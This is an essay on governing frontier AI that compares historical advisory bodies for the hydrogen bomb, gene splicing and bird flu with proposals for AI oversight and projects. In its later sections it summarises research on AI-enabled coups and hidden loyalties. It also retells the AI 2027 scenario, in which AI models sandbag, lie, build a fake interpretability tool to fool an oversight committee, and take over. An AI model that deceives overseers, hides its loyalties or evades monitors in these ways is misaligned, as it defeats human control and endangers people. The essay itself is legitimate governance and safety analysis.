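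The most capable models rarely reached Britain or the EU late. Britain never waited for a model that was then leading the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. The EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could already use the model through their own software. In the first five months of 2026, none of the companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

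The study has some limits as evidence about release laws, since the researchers inferred causes from public sources and a company has a reason to blame regulators for a product that was not ready. More importantly, the data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, so the study cannot show what happens when a regulator opens an investigation or threatens to withdraw a model. The researchers also suggest, in light of the June export order, that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to Europeans than European regulation.

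## Earlier commissions on the hydrogen bomb, gene splicing and bird flu

Many of the proposals for AI would have experts examine a model and advise the officials who decide. The US government has set up similar bodies before. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised on whether to build the hydrogen bomb. In the 1970s another committee wrote safety rules for gene splicing, and in 2011 a biosecurity board considered whether two journals should publish experiments that made bird flu spread more easily. None of these bodies had binding power. The gene-splicing committee had the most influence, largely because the agency it advised also paid for most of the research.

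### The advice against a crash programme

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put American nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five commissioners. The government controlled the materials and owned the laboratories, as it would under some proposals for a national AI project. The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, appointed by the president, to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) points out that the Act did not specify how the committee should get its information or choose its questions.

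In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger reaction, in which atoms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. Deuterium was cheap, and designers could keep adding more of it, so the only limit on the explosion was the size of bomb that a plane or ship could carry.

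The commission asked its advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build the Super. They met on 29 and 30 October under their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of the nine attended, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi and the president of Harvard, James Conant. They heard from the State Department, the commission's intelligence staff and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so they knew roughly what the government knew.

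The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build a bomb and explode it, so the government could not test the idea first and then decide whether to build one.

All eight committee members opposed a crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build the Super, because it could become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but would have asked the Soviet Union to promise not to build it either. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test if Moscow broke its word. The committee still recommended making more material for atomic bombs and adapting the bombs for use on the battlefield.

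Much of the disagreement was about whether it would be dangerous to come second. The advisers argued that if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. The advisers mostly compared how much damage each side could do, while the Joint Chiefs also considered how frightened governments might behave.

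### How the decision moved to three men

The Atomic Energy Commission normally decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. In its November memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), it passed this decision to President Truman because the consequences went so far beyond technical matters. The commissioners were also divided. Chairman David Lilienthal and two others recommended against building the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and go ahead with the bomb if that failed. By the end of the month, Strauss was urging Truman to order development "at the highest priority".

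Supporters of the Super also reached the president through Congress. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, describes how Teller took his case to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. McMahon said the advisers' report made him sick. He toured the weapons laboratories, then sent Truman a 5,000-word letter disputing the report.

On 18 November Truman asked three officials to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Lilienthal opposed the Super and Johnson soon supported it, which made Acheson's opinion especially important. None of the scientists on the General Advisory Committee were in this group.

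Within the three men's staff, Defense officials could see all the commission's technical data but gave it almost none of their own estimates of how useful the bomb would be in a war. So Paul Fine, a commission analyst, made his own. He calculated that unless the Supers were very large, they would destroy little more area than the atomic bombs the country could make with the same materials and plants. He also questioned whether there were enough targets for such a large weapon. The Defense Department should have answered his figures in detail, but its first draft mostly repeated the Joint Chiefs' general conclusions.

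In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs completed a critique of the report from Oppenheimer's committee of scientists. Lilienthal wanted the committee to see the critique, but Truman considered it confidential advice to himself. The committee therefore had no chance to answer the main criticism of its report before he decided.

Partial secrecy also hurt the scientists who opposed the Super. A senator had mentioned the weapon on television in November, and by mid-January it was headline news. Members of Congress began to publicly demand the bomb. The scientists could not explain their reasons without revealing secrets, so the public did not hear the best-informed case against it.

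Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met on the morning of 31 January. Acheson's staff had drafted a directive for the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The draft put off any decision on producing the bomb until the commission had done so, but Johnson had that provision removed. Lilienthal argued that the government should first examine its dependence on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson found little to disagree with but thought pressure from Congress made delay impossible.

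They met Truman at about 12:35 p.m. and left before 12:45. He told them the United States should never use such weapons but had to make them because of Soviet behaviour. The public announcement, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), said the commission would "continue its work" on the hydrogen bomb. A letter to Lilienthal that day, now in the Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files, asked that nobody release further official information about the project without Truman's approval.

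The opponents did get a hearing. Gordon Arneson, who worked on the question for Acheson, recalled in an interview for the Truman Library that Acheson had talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal but was not persuaded. Arneson himself thought there was no real choice, because the Soviet Union and others would build the bomb anyway. Lilienthal believed that if the commission had simply endorsed the Super in November, the government would not have discussed the wider issues at all.

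The advice therefore led to about three months of argument. Truman also ordered a review of American strategy, which might have served Lilienthal's purpose if it had come before the decision. It came afterwards, and the resulting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, argued for a large military build-up.

Most of the remaining caution soon disappeared. Two days after the announcement, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had discussed the Super at wartime Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. By 24 February, Johnson was asking for an "all-out program". The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, using a design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out only in 1951.

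Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) judged that the overruled advice had been basically correct. York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if Truman had accepted it. In the worst plausible case, he thought, the Soviet Union would still have tested a full-scale superbomb in 1955, as it did. Without an American test to spur it on, it might have taken until 1957 or 1958. The United States would have had a warning in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb, and could then have used much better computers to design its own. This answers the fear of coming second fairly well, but only with hindsight, because Truman could not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much Fuchs had told them.

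The bomb was physically hard to build, which also gave Truman time that people deciding about an AI system might not have. The Super seemed to need tritium, another form of hydrogen, and Fine estimated that making enough just for testing might require $150 million of new reactors. Someone who stole a copy of an AI model's weights would not have to build anything comparable.

### What the advice cost Oppenheimer

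In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his work as a government adviser. The case against him rested mainly on his past links with communists and on lies he had told security officers, but it also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

At the hearing, Oppenheimer told the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, that the committee's opposition in its October 1949 report had not been unqualified and permanent. According to testimony in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb then read him the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer admitted that the statement he had signed opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The report itself caused some of the confusion. All eight members agreed to reject an all-out effort "at the present moment", but the majority's separate statement rejected the weapon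 for good.

The hearing also encouraged the misleading idea that the scientists had divided into two fixed camps. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that some changed sides repeatedly. Oppenheimer supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it after the Soviet test. Fermi also changed his mind several times. Advisers ought to be able to change their minds as the facts change, but a suspicious investigator can see this as evidence of disloyalty.

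The commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer. Strauss, who had pressed for the bomb in 1949, was by then its chairman. Henry Smyth, who had opposed the bomb alongside Lilienthal, cast the one vote for Oppenheimer. The majority said it was not punishing Oppenheimer for his advice. That may be true of some members, but any scientist who later advised the government could see that advice given in secret might come up in a security hearing.

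Hewlett and Duncan think the advisers made themselves vulnerable by opposing the Super on moral and political grounds as well as technical ones, because they lost the protection that technical advisers usually have. In a purely technical report, however, the advisers would have said that the bomb would probably work and left out why eight well-informed people were afraid of it. In December 2022 the Department of Energy cancelled the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer because the process had been unfair. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, described him as "Vacated but not Vindicated".

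### Gene splicing and the rules attached to grants

Gene splicing combines DNA from different organisms, usually so that a living cell will copy it. When the technique was new, biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off certain experiments, and researchers largely did so.

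In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most gene-splicing experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous should wait. Critics objected to the narrow guest list and the semi-private meeting. The scientists had taken the unusual step of pausing their own work, but they also decided among themselves when to resume it.

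The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American academic biomedical research, then turned these principles into detailed rules. Their Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which first met immediately after Asilomar, included scientists, lay members and non-voting representatives of federal agencies. According to the NIH, its formal power was to make recommendations to their director.

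The director, Donald Fredrickson, decided against creating a new regulator. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that he thought scientists already understood and accepted decisions by panels of NIH experts. To avoid charges of secrecy, he opened the committee's meetings to the public and published the correspondence and transcripts. This let outsiders see what the advisers knew and argue with it, which nobody outside the government could do in 1949.

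Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. According to the National Library of Medicine, he did not wait for a study of their environmental impact, because he thought it most urgent to let the research go ahead. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks, and a level of biological containment, which meant using weakened organisms that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Each university needed its own biosafety committee to apply the rules.

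The guidelines were binding as a condition of research funding. At first they bound only research that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Fredrickson persuaded President Gerald Ford to set up a committee of federal agencies, and the agencies agreed to require compliance in the recombinant DNA work they funded. The rules still did not cover some privately funded work at universities.

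The NIH extended its guidelines to some privately funded research by attaching the condition to the institution instead of the project. If a university took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research, all such research there had to follow the guidelines, whoever paid for it. If a professor with a private foundation grant ignored them, the university could lose federal funds for other laboratories, so administrators and colleagues had a strong reason to stop the professor.

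The NIH enforced the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants the following year. The penalty could hurt a scientist who depended on federal money, but it came after the experiment.

### Companies outside the rules

A company with no NIH grants had nothing to lose by ignoring the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA research. In 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to find ways to apply the guidelines to all such research, and Kennedy sponsored a bill. It died in a House committee, partly because two committee chairmen disliked each other, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts.

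The NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies, and many took part. Even without a law, they had reason to comply. A company that ignored well-known precautions could be sued after an accident, and visible compliance made it harder for Congress to argue that a law was necessary. But the NIH had little power over a company that refused.

Some local governments went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, paused some experiments in 1976 and then made the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his work to a laboratory in New York. Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. These moves are some evidence that strict local rules can drive research elsewhere, although Biogen may have had other reasons for choosing Geneva.

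By the late 1970s there had been no known accident, and experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were safer than people had feared. In 1978, as this evidence accumulated, the NIH began to relax the containment levels. Some scientists then proposed making the guidelines voluntary for everyone, but in 1982 the advisory committee chose to simplify them and keep them compulsory for institutions with grants. By then the guidelines exempted most common experiments.

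Courts could still block an experiment that the NIH had approved. The original guidelines had banned the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. A later version allowed it with the committee's review and NIH approval, and in 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents from outside the scientific community went to court, which had binding power that the committee lacked, and in 1984 a judge blocked the test because the NIH had not properly studied the environmental risks.

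In the 1990s the committee lost authority over human gene therapy, the use of genes to treat patients. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that in 1992 the NIH director allowed treatments for individual patients without the regular review. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration, which has the legal power to forbid a treatment, agreed to take over the review of research plans. The next year the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee, then revised the plan after public comment. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1996), the changes would affect only experiments on people. The committee continued in a smaller role until 2019, when the NIH replaced it with a body that advises on new biotechnologies in general.

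*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the early guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves, despite more recent failures. The claim seems right about expertise, since scientists did much of the work of writing the rules and judging experiments. It is less convincing about enforcement, which depended on a government agency that could withdraw their funding.

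Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. In 2008 he argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Companies already dominate frontier AI and fund it mostly with investors' money, so a condition on research grants would reach few of the people who build the most capable models. The NIH also took sixteen months to write its rules, which would be slow compared with the pace of new AI models.

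### The bird-flu papers

The NIH also paid for the experiments that caused the bird-flu dispute. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

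US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. The government had created the board in 2004 to advise on research that could do harm as well as good. Its members included microbiologists and experts in public health, law and national security. They could read the full manuscripts but not classify or censor them.

In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory could start a pandemic. Officials passed the request on to the journals, which were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the details to researchers who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu scientists announced a voluntary pause in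 this kind of research, which they planned for 60 days but which lasted a year.

The advice began to lose support in February, when a World Health Organization meeting of 22 people, mostly flu researchers, concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. The group thought the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Also, no one had found a workable way to share the missing details with only some scientists. Export rules and freedom-of-information law both made this difficult.

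The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read revised manuscripts, heard from both scientists and received a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. The majority now thought that the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm and that their benefits for public health were clearer.

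Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. The board did have new evidence, including clarification that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. But Osterholm's objection still matters because an advisory board usually depends on the agency it advises for its briefings, and the NIH had funded the research under review.

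The American board could only advise, and the US government accepted its new advice. Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, whose export rules were binding. Officials treated his manuscript as a controlled export and required a licence before he could send the revised version to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

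### Controlling the experiments through funding

The board had become involved after the viruses already existed and the papers were ready for publication. American policy then moved towards reviewing experiments before they began. The White House acted in October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and old vials of smallpox. It paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding, from any source, to stop such work voluntarily.

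The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments one by one. A funding agency had to refer a proposal if it expected the work to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Government experts then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which made the final decision. This review came at a more useful point than the one in 2011, because refusing the money could prevent the experiment.

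The public found it hard to judge how well the framework worked. In 2019 *Science* reported that the department had approved new bird-flu experiments in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories without announcing it. Officials did not name the reviewers or publish the reviews, which they said contained confidential details of grant applications. Critics replied that the public would bear the risk of an accident and should know who had accepted it. The NIH's gene-splicing committee had faced a similar problem with company secrets in the 1970s but kept most of its meetings open.

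In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that would have made researchers and their universities responsible for identifying risky work early. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for research described in the order as dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. An institution that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

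The order also told officials to develop a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal money, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to control it. The NIH had faced the same gap in its authority with biotechnology companies half a century earlier. Officials had 120 days to write the replacement policy for federally funded work, but they missed the September 2025 deadline.

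## If one project were far ahead of all others

In 1950 President Truman could overrule the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, but he still needed thousands of people to build it. An AI project with a long enough lead might need very few people, because its own models could do most of the work. No developer had such a lead in December 2026. If one gained it, its leaders might be able to ignore the boards, regulators and courts that can restrain them today.

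### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They first note that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that these people can refuse. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely attempt a coup because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

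Davidson and colleagues then imagine AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can also control robots. They estimate that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system day and night. Those copies could replace engineers, civil servants and eventually soldiers, so a leader would no longer need those people's support.

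Employees could also lose power inside the company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. If a company's models could do the research without its staff, employees who wanted to stop a dangerous plan would have little to bargain with.

A leader who replaces people with AI gains little if the AI refuses illegal orders, so it matters whom the AI obeys. Davidson and colleagues expect leaders, even those with no plans to seize power, to push for systems that obey them. In one of their examples, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law but never settle which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

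A system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to serve its users but really serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies, who could have one generation of AI systems build the loyalty into the next. An army might test a system carefully before buying it and still miss a loyalty that someone had introduced much earlier. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal, but so far the deception has been crude and easy to find. Detection methods should improve too, though auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did.

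A few people could also keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. This would be dangerous even if no army used robots, because the group could use the AI for political strategy, propaganda or finding loopholes in a constitution. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some have needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues expect that access will narrow as training costs rise and fewer companies can afford to compete. The first company to automate AI research could also widen its lead over the others. Inside that company, executives might restrict dangerous capabilities for most employees but exempt themselves. American officials would have no legal right to examine the company's private models.

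### Safeguards and the cost of sharing

Davidson and colleagues want rules in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. They say models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or give an AI hidden loyalties. Armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no individual should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. They also want auditors to be able to examine a model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code. Security should protect the model from everyone at the company, including the chief executive, for example by requiring several people to approve any use of a version without safeguards.

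They think contracts between governments and AI companies are especially promising, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this protection is weak, because officials could switch suppliers and penalise the company. Officials would find it more embarrassing to object to a rule against helping with coups, but a government that wanted to remove such a rule could use the same methods.

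The most direct remedy for exclusive access is to share it. Some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, so Davidson and colleagues would treat them differently:

- **Military research.** Few people should have access, and several government bodies should oversee them.
- **Hacking.** People who protect critical systems should get access first, and several parties should monitor how they use it.
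- **AI research.** Employees from different teams and outside auditors should have the same tools as the executives, so that they can look for hidden loyalties.
- **Strategy and persuasion.** The public should have access if possible. If not, developers should include board members, auditors, all the main political parties and friendly foreign governments.

Wider access increases the security risk because any new user might leak or misuse the model, as officials feared when Anthropic gave Mythos to more organisations. For preventing a coup, though, users' independence probably matters more than their number. A few dozen people spread across a board, a court and an opposition party might check one another better than a hundred contractors who all depended on the president.

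A leader determined to take power would try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that many leaders would be opportunists, who might seize power if they had an easy chance but would not spend years creating one. That seems plausible, and it is a good reason to adopt safeguards early, while nobody knows who would benefit from removing them.

### Rivals, factories and institutions

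A project can dominate everyone else only if its rivals stay behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) points out that several American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With similar models, each company could help auditors check a rival's systems or help defend the government against those systems.

How much protection rivals give depends on both the length of the lead and the speed of progress. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a company that makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. A rival one month behind would be missing more than four years of progress at the old pace. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, a one-month lead equals only about two months of progress at the old pace.

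Physical limits are another obstacle, because a model might design a weapon in an afternoon but somebody would still have to build it. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and might cost less than $1 after mass production, but the robots would first need major technical improvements. In *AI 2027*, a company that converted a tenth of American car factories could make about 100,000 robots a month. Converting that many factories in secret would be hard, so a private robot army looks unlikely in the near future. The need for factories would be much less of an obstacle to a president whose army already had robots, or to someone able to hack those robots.

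Courts, legislatures and ordinary officials would also resist, but Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided and too deferential to the president. The American record in 2026 is mixed. A judge suspended most of the measures taken against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute within a month, but no court ruled on the export order before the Commerce Department withdrew it. A month is quick for a court and might be quick enough at the current pace of AI, but it would be much too slow if a company could make years of progress in that time.

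Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that bottlenecks might slow AI down, competitors might soon catch up, and governments might cope easily. But it also says that if progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

### How Mythos changed the argument

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a year after *AI-Enabled Coups* came out, and the model made coups that rely on hacking seem more plausible. Nobody could have used it to take over an army, since armies did not yet have large numbers of fully autonomous weapons to hijack. But a small group with such a model could do something simpler, such as disabling communications during a disputed election. A plot that needs fewer skilled people also has fewer who might refuse to take part or warn the authorities.

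Project Glasswing gave access in the order that Davidson and colleagues had recommended for hacking abilities. But control over the list of users passed from Anthropic's executives to the commerce secretary, and neither had to explain their choices to the public. Davidson and colleagues worry about both company executives and senior officials.

Anthropic's advantage lasted only a few months before OpenAI had comparable models. Such a short lead eases the worry that one company could take over, but it also means more people could soon misuse similar abilities.

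### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast they hoped would not come true. It is a useful example because it specifies who decides what happens to a dangerous model, what they know and how they vote.

The fictional American company OpenBrain leads the field with a secret project that includes 200 of its employees and 50 government officials. Of these employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and only 10 work on alignment, which means getting the models to pursue their intended goals. By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 do most of the company's research.

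The alignment team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. Each result could have an innocent explanation. The public learns about this only when a whistleblower gives a memo to the *New York Times*.

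The government then amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several officials. The government also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

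AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge when a committee votes 6–4 either to keep using the AI system Agent-4 or to slow down. The committee has the same evidence in both endings, and the result would change if two members switched their votes.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that it never appears. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which works in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted with the results and gives Agent-5 more autonomy. Eventually AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. For months, the committee's members have the authority to stop the project but no reliable evidence that they should.

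In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers ask isolated copies the same questions, and the contradictory answers expose Agent-4's lies. OpenBrain shuts it down and replaces it with systems that reason in English that people can read. Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of five American competitors' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%.

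The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that its formal orders to the AI outrank any individual leader's. All members must approve changes to the AI's basic instructions, and each can read the records of everyone's conversations with it, so no member can secretly get its help in plotting against the others. During the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties the same access to AI campaign advice.

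Humans stay in control in this ending, but power rests with a small committee. Its members can watch one another, but voters and Congress can't see the records and have no clear way to remove any member except the president. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave open whether the committee later hands its power to Congress or keeps it. They don't recommend this arrangement and think the ending is optimistic about how easily researchers could align the models. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique on an online forum, adds that big technology companies have enough political influence to complicate any attempt to nationalise them.

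*AI 2027* has an AI that matches the best human coders by March 2027. The story shows roughly the single most likely timeline, and in 2025 its authors already thought AI would probably take somewhat longer. In July 2025, they made their median forecast for this milestone a year and a half later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier again. The story's dates are therefore still earlier than its authors expect, but the gap is smaller than it was at the end of 2025.

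### National, competing and international projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority access to the supplies they needed. The original project differed in that the US Army ran it and the government owned the main plants. The recommendation did not specify who would hold a model's weights or decide whether to release it.

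Most proposals leave some of these questions open. The table gives the arrangement that each design would most naturally lead to.

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who pays | Who can remove the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The government, or contractors under its security rules | The president and appointed officials | Taxpayers, through Congress | The president |
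| Competing companies under regulation | Each company | Each company, unless a regulator can stop it | Investors and customers | Company boards and whoever chooses them |
| An international consortium | The consortium, at sites its members protect | Member governments, probably by weighted vote | Member governments and perhaps investors | A board that represents the members |

A national project would make the president responsible for most of these decisions. Voters could replace the president, which they can't do with a company's chief executive, but elections are years apart. Congress could refuse to fund a secret project only if it knew enough about it to object. A separate agency might not add much protection, since the Atomic Energy Commission did not have the final say on the hydrogen bomb.

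Competing companies divide these powers, and a customer or government that distrusts one developer can turn to another. But each company also has a reason to release its model before a competitor does. Regulation could reduce that pressure if it applied to all of them equally.

An international consortium would keep other countries from having to depend on American officials or companies. On its podcast, Forethought compares several versions, including a project led by the United Nations and a coalition led by the United States. One model is Intelsat, a consortium that began operating communications satellites in the 1960s. Its members paid for the system and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment, so the United States had the most votes at first. The US government might accept a similar consortium for AI, but other members could end up paying for a project they could not stop.

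A separate Forethought note tentatively concludes that an international AGI project is feasible and desirable. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, though its author expects the details to be wrong. That caution is sensible because the treaty would have to settle votes, costs and security before anyone knew what the first AGI could do, and because governments would bargain differently if one of them already had a large lead.

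Countries could instead agree on limits and leave development to companies. Kokotajlo's team proposed this in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly under the plan, which would also avoid giving one project all the power.

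A deal like this depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating. *AI 2027* describes inspectors who check that chips are switched off, and tamper-resistant devices that report what working chips are doing. Neither method would find every hidden data centre. A hidden centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, which might be tolerable for a short time, but a successful cheat would gain more the longer the chips elsewhere stayed off.

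### Would one Western project be safer?

Davidson and Hadshar addressed part of this question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compared several Western projects with a single one that combined their staff and computing power. They found it very unclear which would be better, but their best guess was that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

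The strongest argument for a merger is that Western companies would stop racing one another. A single project could spend longer on safety without losing customers to a competitor. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that competition can also improve safety, since companies examine one another's products and want to look more responsible. Amazon, which sells its own AI models, did something like this with Fable 5. Davidson and Hadshar also thought governments could probably regulate the worst effects of a race. That looked more doubtful by December 2026, because Congress had not passed a law on frontier models and the companies were still debating how to pace themselves.

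A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining computing power might lengthen the United States' lead, giving it more time to pause at a dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Pausing might also be politically impossible for a project created to beat China. And a merged project could be slower than expected, since it would have more bureaucracy and fewer independent teams trying new ideas.

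Some critics think such a slowdown would be a major benefit, because it would leave more time for safety research. Others argue that every additional AGI project is another chance to build a misaligned system. This second argument is strongest if a single failure could be catastrophic. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so they worry relatively more about who controls the AI. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project.

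A merger could improve security, because one project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Davidson and Hadshar expect that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but would also lead China to put more effort into stealing them. A merger might therefore do more to keep weights from terrorists than from a well-funded intelligence agency. The government could also require strong security at several companies without merging them.

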